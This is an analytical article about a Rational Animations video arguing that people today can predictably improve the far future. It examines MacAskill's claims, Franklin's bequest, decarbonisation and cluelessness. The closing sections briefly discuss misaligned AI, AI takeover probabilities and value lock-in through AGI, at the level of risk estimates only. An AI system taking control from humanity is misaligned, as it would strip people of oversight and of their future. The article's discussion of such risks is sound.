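# "Can we make the future a million years from now go better?": the Rational Animations video on longtermism

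## The video, its makers and the question it answers

*Can we make the future a million years from now go better?* is an animated video about longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral priorities today. The YouTube channel Rational Animations released it in August 2022 for the launch of *What We Owe the Future*, Oxford philosopher William MacAskill's case for longtermism, written for general readers. The video addresses one part of that case, which is whether people alive today, who will certainly change the future somehow, can improve the far future in a way they can foresee.

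Many longtermists belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. The movement holds much of its public discussion on the EA Forum, where the channel's founder, who goes by the name Writer, posted the script on 16 August 2022, the day the book came out. The video's title on YouTube is a question, but Writer made it an assertion for the forum post, Rational Animations' *We can make the future a million years from now go better*, and for a copy on LessWrong, a neighbouring forum about human reasoning. In the script, Writer answers yes, but closes by asking viewers who still disagree to leave a comment.

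The script is about 1,600 words long, or roughly ten minutes at an ordinary speaking pace. The narrator is very probably Robert Miles, who also makes videos about AI safety. He narrated the channel's earlier video on longtermism, and Writer refers to him as the narrator in forum comments from around 2022.

### How the video came about

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a research centre, asked Writer for a video to coincide with the book launch and supplied the book in advance. Writer disclosed this at the top of the forum post. The YouTube description, which the Lifeboat Foundation's futurist website reposted as *Can we make the future a million years from now go better?*, includes the same disclosure and adds that the channel was happy to help spread longtermist ideas. It also links to a page for buying the book and to a page for donating to the Longtermism Fund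 on the website of the charity Giving What We Can.

According to the EA Forum's reference page *Forethought Foundation*, MacAskill founded the organisation in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it shut down in 2024. He was still its director when the book appeared, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin's introduction to a 2022 interview with him for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. Wiblin also lists Giving What We Can among the organisations MacAskill co-founded. Forethought Research, which MacAskill also co-founded, is separate from the Forethought Foundation.

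So the author's research centre requested the video, and the donation link led to a charity he had helped to start. This doesn't make the arguments any worse, but the video is advocacy made in cooperation with the book's side, not an independent assessment. Writer doesn't mention a fee in either disclosure. It is not public whether Forethought paid one, or whether MacAskill contributed to the script.

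Forethought's role in some other films is clearer. Motionographer's *The Most Important Century*, a studio credit, names Forethought and the educational video maker TED-Ed as clients for three animated films on longtermism. A Happier World, a small YouTube channel, started a series on the book the day it launched. The EA Forum's *What We Owe the Future* lists episodes up to April 2023. The last episode of the series summarised the chapter on what readers can do.

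This was part of a large publicity campaign. Two weeks after the book's publication, James Aitchison (2022), in *Will MacAskill Media for WWOTF*, counted 16 podcasts, 18 articles and six other items, including this video and animations from the science channels Kurzgesagt and Primer.

### The channel

Writer and one collaborator started Rational Animations in February 2021. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, Writer (2021) described its long-term mission as making "high-quality animated videos about rationality and Effective Altruism". Rationality here means the study of how to think and decide better, which is LessWrong's main subject. Writer hoped to bring these ideas to a wider audience and, if the channel did well, to raise money for charities.

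At first, Writer did everything except the animation and graphics, including the narration, and described the first three animated videos as trials. They covered Bitcoin, the halo effect (our tendency to assume that attractive people have other good qualities) and the planning fallacy (our tendency to underestimate how long a task will take). Writer also promised not to push viewers towards the EA Forum or LessWrong, fearing that a sudden influx of people would spoil the discussion there. The 2022 script never mentions effective altruism by name, which fits that caution.

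The channel has since grown and changed its emphasis. By April 2025 it described itself as a team of about 40 with a particular focus on AI safety, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats*. By August 2026 it had about 470,000 subscribers and 34 million views, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*.

### The 2021 video and the objection to it

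The 2022 video is a sequel to one from 2021, which introduced longtermism and drew on two papers. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, argues that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. This is a more demanding thesis than the one in the book. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplied the numbers.

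Bostrom supposes that an average star could sustain 10 billion people. The Virgo supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, so it could hold 10^23 people at once. If humanity will one day settle those stars, every delay loses the lives people would have lived there in the meantime. Bostrom puts the loss at about 100 trillion lives for each second of delay. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. If a life lasts seventy years, or about 2.2 × 10^9 seconds, a steady population of 10^23 has about 4.5 × 10^13 births a second, or 45 trillion.

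In the video this is only a first step, because by the same reasoning survival matters far more than speed. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. We would lose all of that future in such a catastrophe, but only a small part of it through a delay. Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth as much as bringing technological development forward by 10 million years. This follows if the future could last a billion years or more, since one per cent of that is at least 10 million years.

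Writer used the comparison to explain expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The example was a 16 per cent chance of human extinction, mistakenly credited to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate is for existential catastrophe of any kind over the next hundred years. Writer also allowed for viewers who care about people who exist or will exist anyway, but see no value in creating extra people. For them, Writer said, speed and safety matter about equally, since either could give people now alive much longer and better lives.

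The 2021 video gave no argument that we can lower the risk by a percentage point, or do anything else whose effects on the far future we can foresee. The most-liked comment raised this problem, saying that it seems impossible to predict whether an event will be good or bad for the future. The viewer wrote that "the world is an extremely chaotic system" and thought it naive to suppose that we can know the value of our actions a million years from now.

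In a chaotic system, small initial differences grow into large ones. A late train changes who meets whom, and so which children are born and what they go on to do. After enough generations, nobody could trace the result back to the train or have predicted it. Philosophers discuss a closely related objection, called cluelessness, which holds that we cannot tell whether the long-run effects of our actions are good or bad on balance.

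Writer opens the 2022 video with the viewer's comment and calls it reasonable. Rational Animations concedes that longtermism would be moot if we had no way of being confident that our actions do good on net in the long run. The potential size of the future is not enough to justify it.

This is a real concession, and Writer had to make it because a vast future means an action can affect an enormous number of people, whether it helps or harms them. The 10^23 people in Bostrom's supercluster therefore raise the stakes of a choice but don't help us tell which option is better.

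### MacAskill's three claims

To show where the missing piece belongs, Writer lays out the three claims on which MacAskill's argument rests: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better.

The first is a claim about values. MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space. He argues that if someone drops a glass bottle on a hiking trail and a child later cuts herself on the pieces, the harm is the same whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. He claims only that future people count significantly, not that they always count as much as our families and contemporaries.

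The second claim, about numbers, appears to contain an error. Writer says that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, about a million years, future generations will outnumber ours by a thousand to one. In the book, MacAskill assumes the same lifespan and a population that stays at its current size, and gets eighty trillion future people, or ten thousand for each person now alive.

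A simple calculation supports the book. With a constant population, the number of future people is the population times the years remaining, divided by the average length of a life. For 8 billion people, a million years and today's life expectancy of 73, that gives about 110 trillion future people, or nearly 14,000 for each person alive today. But some of humanity's million years have already passed. Our World in Data deducts 200,000 years, which lowers the ratio to about 11,000 to one. MacAskill dates our species to 300,000 years ago, and deducting that gives about 9,600 to one. The size of the population doesn't affect these ratios as long as it stays constant, because the number of future people is proportional to it.

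A ratio of a thousand to one requires a future population about a tenth the size of today's. MacAskill works through such a case in his online notes to *What We Owe the Future*, with a population of 775 million lasting a million years. Writer may have had that case in mind, though the script mentions no fall in population, or may have left out a zero. Either way, the video understates the number of future people on its own assumption, so correcting the mistake would strengthen the second claim. A million years is also a modest guess by the book's standards. MacAskill points out that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough at present population levels for a million future people for each person alive today.

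The video is about the third claim. Writer states it more strictly than MacAskill's slogan does, saying that people today have the power to influence the far future positively and in a predictable way. The word "predictable" matters because, by the viewer's own account of chaos, practically everything we do affects the far future. To answer the objection, Writer has to show that we can know the direction of the effect beforehand for at least some actions.

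"Better" also covers more than the 2021 video did. MacAskill distinguishes two ways of improving the future. The first is to prevent existential catastrophe, so that there are more future lives. The second, which he calls trajectory change, is a lasting change in how good civilisation is while it survives, for instance in its moral values. Bostrom's comparison between speed and safety leaves out trajectory change. Trajectory change also matters for the chaos objection, because someone could believe that we know how to make extinction less likely but doubt that we know how to improve the values of the distant future.

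Writer's conclusion from the three claims is weaker than the thesis of the 2021 video. Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism is the view that far-future effects determine which option is best in a wide class of decisions. In the book, MacAskill argues only that the long-term future should be one key priority among others. This makes the third claim somewhat easier to defend, because Writer only needs to show that there are enough foreseeable opportunities to deserve serious attention, not that we can foresee the distant effects of most of what we do.

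Writer gives three arguments that there are ways to make the distant future go better. First, people in the past deliberately tried to shape the distant future and succeeded to varying degrees. Second, some actions look likely to do good in almost any future, and the main example is replacing fossil fuels with cleaner energy. Third, we live in an unusual period of rapid growth and worldwide communication, in which small changes may have very lasting effects.

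## Past examples and decarbonisation as evidence

Writer's first argument is historical and rests on four examples from MacAskill's book. If sound, it shows that the chaos objection isn't true of everything we do.

Two of the examples are pieces of writing. In the sonnet that begins by comparing a young man to a summer's day, Shakespeare promises that the poem will keep the man's memory alive forever. In the fifth century BC, Thucydides wanted later generations to understand the war between Athens and Sparta, and wrote that his history "was done to last forever". We still read both, though scholars disagree about who Shakespeare's young man was.

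The third example is John Adams, later the second president of the United States. Adams expected American institutions to last for thousands of years, and thought it vital that they "begin right", because a country that started wrong would only get back on course by accident. The US constitution has lasted, but Adams's warning also applies to its mistakes. The framers made a terrible one by protecting slavery, which ended only after a civil war. A lasting institution shows that its founders had influence, but not that they made the future better.

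### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin's bequest is the best of the four examples, because he wrote down what he expected and we can check it. As Writer tells the story, a French mathematician teased Franklin in 1784 with the idea of leaving money to grow for 500 years, and Franklin thanked him and did something similar. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. According to the historical article *Ben Franklin’s Gift that Keeps on Giving* (Schwartz, 2009), the cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and wanted to start a business. After a hundred years, the cities would spend about three-quarters of the fund on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred.

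Writer says the funds had grown to $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia by 1990. Schwartz gives $4.5 million and $2 million, which add up to the $6.5 million reported for 1991 in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995), a history dissertation on the trusts. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) also gives about $4.5 million for Boston. Its much lower figure for Philadelphia, $520,000, is probably the city's own share, since Franklin left most of the final sum to the state. Writer's figures are therefore 10 to 15 per cent too high, which makes little difference to the argument.

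The writer leaves out Franklin's forecast, which matters more. According to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017), he expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century, which is what £1,000 becomes at 5 per cent a year (1.05^100 is about 131). Yenawine puts the forecast for the full two centuries at $36 million for both cities together, so the funds ended up with 18 per cent of what Franklin had predicted.

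| | Value in 1890 | Yearly growth, 1790–1890 | Value in 1990 | Yearly growth, 1890–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's forecast, per city | $582,000 | 5.0% | $18 million | 5.0% |
| Boston | $431,756 | 4.7% | $4.5 million | 3.8% |
| Philadelphia | about $100,000 | 3.2% | $2 million | 4.5% |

The growth rates are approximate. They start from $4,444, the value of £1,000 at the time, and assume that each city kept a quarter of its fund for the second century.

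Both cities started with the same sum and the same instructions, but after a hundred years Philadelphia had less than a quarter as much as Boston. A difference of 1.5 percentage points in annual growth is enough to produce that gap, which came from how people managed the money. Schwartz writes that officials in Philadelphia diverted large sums to cover public debt, while officials in Boston spent large sums on favourite building projects. In the second century, Philadelphia's remaining money grew faster than Boston's. Franklin could foresee that his money would grow a great deal, but he could not know which city would manage it better, or when.

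Franklin had even less control over how the money was used. Yenawine finds that the managers in both cities failed to keep lending to individuals, which was the purpose of the scheme. By the 1890s, apprenticeship was dying out as a way to learn a trade. Franklin's descendants also sued for the money and lost.

Even so, the bequest did some good. Boston used its payout to start a technical college, which had taught more than 85,000 students by the time Schwartz wrote. In Philadelphia, much of the money went to a science museum, and the Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* records a second gift of $850,000 after 200 years. Writer's claim that the historical figures succeeded "to varying degrees" is fair for Franklin.

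### What four successes can show

Franklin's plan ran for 200 years, or 0.02 per cent of a million years. When the video came out, the US constitution was about 235 years old (0.02 per cent), the sonnet a little over 400 (0.04 per cent) and Thucydides' history about 2,400 (0.24 per cent). If a million years were scaled down to one year, Franklin's plan would have lasted less than two hours, and Thucydides would have written his history about 21 hours ago.

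The oldest examples are also the least useful to Writer, because they involve preserving information. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that information can last forever but that preserving it has only "a very mild benefit". The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the same point with a more extreme example in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years, but burying it won't have made anybody's life better.

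One commenter on LessWrong called the examples "very much cherry-picked" and wrote that anyone who thought for five minutes could find equally good cases of good intentions that led to disaster. The commenter also pointed out that we don't know how the world would have developed if Franklin or Adams had done nothing. The comment also cites Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity*, in which an organisation edits history to spare people suffering and, by doing so, keeps humanity from reaching the stars.

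The charge of cherry-picking is a good one. Suppose that four people in history had tried to shape the distant future and succeeded. A list of successes would look the same whether five people had tried or 10,000. We would also have trouble finding the failures, because they leave so few traces. For example, plenty of poets have promised somebody immortality in verse, and the poems that failed most completely are lost. In Writer's defence, a single success is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever do this. But Writer wants to show that we can influence the far future predictably, and for that we need to know how often people who try succeed, and how often they do harm instead.

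The missing comparison is a weaker complaint, because it applies to every claim about causes in history. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), thinks it is a deep problem for any theory that judges actions by their actual consequences. One remedy he considers is to judge them by probabilities instead. This would suit Writer, who only needs to show that an action makes a better future more likely, not exactly what would have happened without it.

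Nobody appears to have systematically studied past attempts to shape the distant future. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts for more than a century ahead, and considers the history of such thinking "more notable for its failures than for its successes". He allows for exceptions, such as the founders of family fortunes, who may have had some idea of how their heirs would fare.

The closest available evidence comes from persistence studies, in which economists look for historical events with lasting effects. David Thorstad reviews the field in *The scope of longtermism* and finds that most of the results are negative. American bombers devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations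 by the mid-1950s.

Researchers have reported some lasting effects. The African slave trade may have lowered trust and incomes in the worst-affected regions to this day, and the plough may have shaped how men and women divide work. Thorstad notes that other scholars dispute many of these findings, and that the short-term effects were usually about as important as the lasting ones. Hardly any of these cases involved someone trying to improve the distant future, so they are evidence of how rarely effects last, but not of how often such attempts succeed. MacAskill looked for one kind of lasting effect, a technology that the world was stuck with after an early choice. He told 80,000 Hours that he had found "approximately zero" plausible examples, and he doesn't accept the usual story about the QWERTY keyboard.

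### The case for decarbonisation

Writer's second argument concerns robustly positive actions, which look good in almost any future. The argument doesn't depend on history. MacAskill treats decarbonisation, the switch from fossil fuels to cleaner energy, as a proof of concept for such actions and a baseline for judging other ideas.

The case for decarbonisation has three steps, which support the third claim to very different degrees. Writer begins with health. Pollution contributes to cancer, heart disease and lung disease, and causes 3.6 million early deaths a year. This is an excellent reason to decarbonise, but it concerns the present and the near future, so even someone who thought the year 1,000,000 completely unpredictable could accept it.

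Next, Writer argues that decarbonisation speeds up clean technology and so makes technological or economic stagnation less likely. This could matter for a long time if stagnation would otherwise be permanent. But if the world would have developed the same technology fifty years later anyway, the gain is fifty years of cleaner energy, which is valuable but doesn't change the far future.

Only the last step could matter in a million years. If a catastrophe destroyed civilisation and left only a small part of the population alive, the survivors would find it easier to rebuild industry with some coal still in the ground. Suppose, for illustration, that such a collapse has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that in one case out of ten humanity would recover only if that coal were available. Leaving the coal in the ground then adds a tenth of a percentage point to humanity's chance of a long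 future. By the reasoning in Bostrom's paper, that is worth about as much as speeding up technological development by a million years.

Coal also lasts a long time underground, so leaving it there is more likely to have a lasting effect than most policies are. But later generations would have to leave it there too, and a country that closes its mines this century may reopen them in the next. Cheap clean energy would give people less reason to reopen them, so the argument about technology supports the argument about rebuilding.

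Writer says it's really hard to see how decarbonisation might turn out to be bad. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since a badly managed transition could make energy more expensive and slow growth in poor countries, and more nuclear power could spread materials for nuclear weapons. These harms seem unlikely to outweigh the benefits. In his introduction to the Mindscape episode *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future*, the physicist Sean Carroll, who has doubts about longtermism, lists climate damage among the "pretty obvious" cases where we know what is worse for the future. He finds the dangers of pandemics and superintelligent AI harder to judge.

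The general rule Writer draws from the example is less safe. According to Writer, if an action turns out well in vastly more futures than badly, we can be pretty sure we should take it. But this leaves out how good or bad the results are. An action might bring a gain of 1 in 99 per cent of futures and a loss of 200 in the other 1 per cent. By Writer's rule we should take it, but its expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so on average it does more harm than good. With those odds, the action is worth taking only if the loss is smaller than 99.

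Longtermists in particular can't ignore the size of an outcome, since they care about existential catastrophe mainly because so much is at stake. Decarbonisation probably also passes the stricter test, because a critic would have to describe a fairly likely future in which it does harm far greater than the good it usually does. The obvious candidate is a future with a nuclear war, and anyone making that case properly should estimate the risk of one rather than count futures.

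### Cluelessness

A rule about the proportion of good futures also assumes that we can say how likely the different futures are. Philosophers were arguing about this long before the video. In 2000 James Lenman published a paper against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out his argument. Many actions change who is born, just as a late train does, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If rightness depends on the actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly. We couldn't even say that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we obviously can, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

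Greaves, who wrote the paper on strong longtermism with MacAskill, gives a careful reply in *Cluelessness* (2016). She first rejects two easy answers. She argues that the effects of an action don't fade with time, because helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child a couple conceives. She also uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects don't cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. For a million effects it is about 800 units, far more than the value of helping one person across a road.

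We can't know which of two actions will turn out better, but we can still compare their expected values. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves argues that we should give both stories the same probability, so they make no difference to the decision. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an EA Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that saving a child still has an expected value of one life saved, however little we know about the long run.

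Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, by which we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. In its general form, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you could give it a 50 per cent chance of being red, because it is either red or not, or a 10 per cent chance, because you count ten possible colours. Greaves accepts this but thinks the principle clearly works in some cases, such as a coin you know nothing about, and that helping the old lady is one of them.

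This is a good answer to Lenman and to the YouTube viewer's worry about chaos, but it helps Writer less than it might seem to, because it removes unforeseeable effects from the decision. Longtermists need the far future to count, so they need reasons to think an action will tend to push it in one direction.

Once we have such reasons, we often have them on both sides. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and her example is a charity that hands out malaria bed nets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign charity might also make governments less likely to provide health care themselves. These arguments aren't symmetrical like the stories about the old lady, so we can't just give them equal weight. Decarbonisation raises the same problem, because it could help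 prevent 3.6 million deaths a year, which would also change the size of the population.

Greaves suggests that in such cases we might hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one, some of which might favour the bed nets and others something else. She admits that a sceptic could be right that we should just act on our best estimate. In the EA Forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, one participant observes that similar arguments would make us clueless about our own interests, yet nobody walks blindly into a road. By contrast, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves's paper, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases doesn't hold and that the problem is worse than she believes.

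Thorstad thinks long-term considerations outweigh short-term ones in some decisions, but in fewer than many longtermists suppose. He argues that our evidence about long-run effects is usually so weak that we should consider good and bad ones almost equally likely. He points out that we still can't say whether the Roman destruction of Carthage, more than 2,000 years ago, was good or bad for us. There may also be excellent options that don't help us choose because nobody has thought of them.

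His main exception is a US programme to track asteroids, which has found about 95 per cent of the nearby ones over a kilometre across at a cost of $70 million. Thorstad calculates that it cost about $7 per expected future life saved, on a low estimate of 10 trillion future lives, but he seems to have left out the chance of an impact. He says that such an asteroid hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries and that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With both numbers included, the cost is about $42,000 per life. Using MacAskill's 80 trillion future people, it falls to about $5,000, similar to the several thousand dollars Thorstad gives for the best short-term charities. The programme is therefore clearly more cost-effective than those charities only if there will be more future people than that, as most longtermists expect.

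### How long effects last

Even a change we know is good may not last. Tarsney built a model to find out how much this matters. Each year there is some chance, r, of an event that cancels the effect of our action. A later generation might undo the change, or the same change might have happened by then even without us. If r is constant, the chance that the effect lasts t years is about e^(−rt).

Small yearly risks add up in this formula. An effect with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year lasts a thousand years on average, which would be a long time for a law or an institution. But its chance of lasting 10,000 years is e^(−10), or about 0.0045 per cent. An effect would need a yearly risk below about 0.00007 per cent to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

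The formula also shows how little we can learn from Thucydides. Something with a yearly risk of 1 in 3,500 has an even chance of lasting 2,400 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. With a yearly risk of one in a million, it is almost certain to last 2,400 years and has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million. The survival of a single example from ancient Greece is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, even before we allow for cherry-picking.

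Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years, and he deliberately assumes a tiny increase of 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity later settles other stars, the research does more good as long as r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year. If we stay on Earth, r has to be below about 0.0000012 per cent, which is very demanding. With more generous assumptions about how much the money achieves and how many people the solar system will support, the limit on r if we stay here rises to 0.6 per cent.

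The best reply to pessimism about r is that we don't know its value. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is only one in a million. The overall chance of an effect lasting 10,000 years is then about 1 per cent, some 200 times higher than if we had used the average risk. Almost all of that chance comes from the unlikely case in which the risk is one in a million. When Tarsney allows for this kind of uncertainty, the long-term option does better even on cautious assumptions. But this may be only because of minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits, and he is uneasy about basing decisions on those.

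In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill use attractor states to answer the objection that we can't influence the far future. These are conditions that the world tends to stay in once it enters them, and extinction is the clearest example. Tarsney likewise suspects that preventing existential catastrophe does more lasting good than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can reverse a reform or might soon have made it anyway.

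## Our unusual century, and what the video says about AI and extinction

Writer's third argument is that we live at an unusually good time to influence the far future, because the world is changing very fast and is very closely connected, and neither condition can last. If this is right, the poor record of earlier attempts matters less, since Franklin and Thucydides didn't have our opportunities.

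### Growth and the number of atoms

Rational Animations takes its evidence about growth from a calculation in the book. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years becomes 1.02^10,000 times as large. The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086, so the economy grows by a factor of about 10^(0.0086 × 10,000), or 10^86.

MacAskill compares this with the amount of matter we could use. Nothing travels faster than light, so in ten thousand years we could reach at most the stars within ten thousand light years, a region with fewer than 10^67 atoms. Dividing 10^86 by 10^67 gives 10^19, so each atom would have to yield ten million trillion times as much as the whole world produces today.

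Writer repeats this ratio correctly but leaves out the number of atoms, so viewers can't see where it comes from. Writer also calls 2 per cent the current growth rate. MacAskill writes that growth has averaged about 3 per cent in recent decades, and supposes that it slows to 2. At 3 per cent the economy would grow by a factor of 10^128, so the mistake makes the argument look weaker than it is.

MacAskill credits the argument to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who built on work by the economist Robin Hanson. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky calculates that 8,200 years of 2 per cent growth would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times larger, while our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. A reader on the forum found the connection between GDP and atoms unclear. The complaint is fair, because GDP measures what people will pay for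 things, and a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky accepts that people might one day discover some experience they value almost without limit, but he wouldn't bet on it. In any case, Writer's argument only needs growth to slow within the next ten thousand years, which is very hard to deny.

But ten thousand years is a hundred centuries. If growth continued until the year 5000, there would be about thirty more fast-growing centuries, counting ours, and nothing in the calculation would make ours more important than the others. MacAskill claims only that we live in an enormously influential time, and he has argued elsewhere against the idea that it is the most influential ever. Writer needs something else to happen in this century to single it out, and the only candidate in the script is AI.

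### Connectedness and the rolling ball

For more than fifty thousand years, people on different continents had no way to communicate. The Roman Empire and Han China each contained up to 30 per cent of the world's population and barely knew of each other. Now an idea can cross the world in minutes, so a small group can influence everyone. Writer expects this to end if humanity spreads to other stars, because a message to even the nearest one would take years. Eventually the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies permanently.

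MacAskill puts that final separation about 150 billion years away, which is 150,000 times the million years in the video's title, so it has little to do with our century. The distance between stars could divide humanity much sooner, but only if people settle other star systems. If they stay on Earth, worldwide communication could last as long as humanity does, and later generations would have the same power to influence everyone and could undo what we had done. The case for lasting effects is stronger if people leave, because settlers might take today's values with them, and nobody could then change those values everywhere at once.

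Writer concludes that humanity is "temporarily out of equilibrium" and ends the argument with an image from the book, which compares civilisation to a giant ball rolling over rugged ground. The ball will eventually come to rest in a valley or a chasm, and while it is still moving, a small push can change which one.

The image works only if civilisation settles down when growth slows, and history gives little support for this. MacAskill estimates that the economy grew by only about 0.1 per cent a year in the agricultural era, yet empires and religions rose and fell throughout that time.

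A ball that a small push can send into a different valley also illustrates the chaotic system in the YouTube viewer's comment. If we can't see the ground ahead, we don't know which way to push, and other people will push the ball after us. Writer's third argument therefore gives us reason to expect our actions to have large effects, but no reason to think we can foresee them. The argument is most useful where we already know the right direction, and the obvious case is keeping the ball out of a chasm.

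### What Writer says about extinction and AI

Writer spends little time on that case. After several paragraphs on decarbonisation, Writer devotes one sentence to policies against "a deadly pandemic and other existential risks that could wipe out humanity". Later, Writer says that the technologies we develop this century "might spell our destruction" or set the values of future humanity, but doesn't name any of these technologies.

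The video mentions AI once, when Writer says that growth could explode with the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Writer never presents AI as an extinction risk or mentions misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. This omission is surprising for longtermists in 2022. In an interview published that month, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, besides pandemics, their other big focus "by far" was AI.

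Writer refers viewers to the channel's previous video, from July 2022, which is mostly about AI. It adapts Karnofsky's essay series on why this could be the most important century in history. Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose forecast is central to it, wrote several paragraphs.

Barnett argues that growth has sped up over the long run and could do so again. He describes a pile of gold that starts the day as one piece and doubles after twelve hours, then after six more, then after three. Since 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 24, the pile becomes infinite at midnight. After t hours it contains 24/(24 − t) pieces, a pattern economists call hyperbolic growth. In 2020 David Roodman fitted such a curve to historical data and found that it reached infinity in about 2047. Barnett warns against taking the date seriously, because resources are finite and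 the figures for ancient economies are unreliable.

The explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and, for most of history, higher output supported more people. The loop weakened when population growth began to slow in the 1960s. AI could restore it, because companies can copy digital workers far faster than parents can raise children.

Cotra estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI that could automate research. The computation required depends on the size of the AI and how much trial and error it needs. She bases the size on the human brain, and guesses that current algorithms are about a tenth as efficient as the brain. The amount of trial and error is much less certain. It could be anything from a person's first twenty years of experience to the whole of evolution, though she thinks both extremes unlikely. She then projects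 computer prices and budgets forward, and finds a roughly 50 per cent chance that training will be affordable by 2052.

Cotra later moved her date closer. In September 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 32 per cent chance of AI with general human abilities within 20 years, and an 81 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. Such answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2016 survey that Barnett cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do any job better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who were asked instead when AI would automate all human labour gave a median of 2136.

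Barnett discusses misaligned AI in two short paragraphs near the end of the July video. He calls it a "harrowing possibility" that advanced AI will be to us what humans have been to other animals, and points viewers to Miles's own channel for more. Even here he doesn't say that AI could kill everyone. He mentions human extinction earlier, alongside endless wars, famines and pandemics.

The 2021 video did give a figure for the chance of extinction, the 16 per cent wrongly credited to Ord, and correcting it took two attempts. A forum commenter pointed out that Ord's one-in-six estimate is for this century only. Writer added a note to the video's description, but the note still called the figure the chance of human extinction. After another commenter explained that Ord's estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, Writer revised the note. The introduction to the 2022 forum post includes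 a promise to correct some claims from the earlier video, but the script doesn't mention Ord's estimate.

### AI in What We Owe the Future

MacAskill gives AI much more space in the book, and his main concern is value lock-in, meaning one set of values persisting for an extremely long time. According to the EA Forum summary, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn as wide a range of tasks as humans, might make this permanent. It could copy itself any number of times and never die, so the people who controlled it could keep their ideology in power for as long as civilisation lasted. MacAskill compares today's moral views to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools.

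He discusses AI takeover separately from most extinction risks. If AI systems took control from humanity, he writes, they would continue civilisation, and it is an open question how good or bad that civilisation would be. Takeover would therefore be a kind of trajectory change, even if it killed us all.

MacAskill gives his probabilities in an endnote. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3 per cent, and thinks most of the risk we face comes from scenarios involving a hot or cold war between great powers. He puts the chance of faster-than-exponential growth at about 30 per cent and the chance of stagnation at 35 per cent. Ord, in *The Precipice*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10 per cent.

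In a forum comment after the launch, MacAskill wrote that he, like most people working on existential risk, thought the large majority of it came from AI. He added that AI risk hadn't tested well with the educated general public. The comment is hard to reconcile with the endnote, and suggests that he chose the book's emphasis partly with its audience in mind. Writer may have done the same, or may have thought the July video had already covered AI.

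### Why extinction is a special case

Preventing extinction is probably the best support for the third claim, because nobody would be left to reverse an extinction. "We're not coming back from that," MacAskill told 80,000 Hours. In Tarsney's model, the yearly chance of something reversing the effect would be close to zero.

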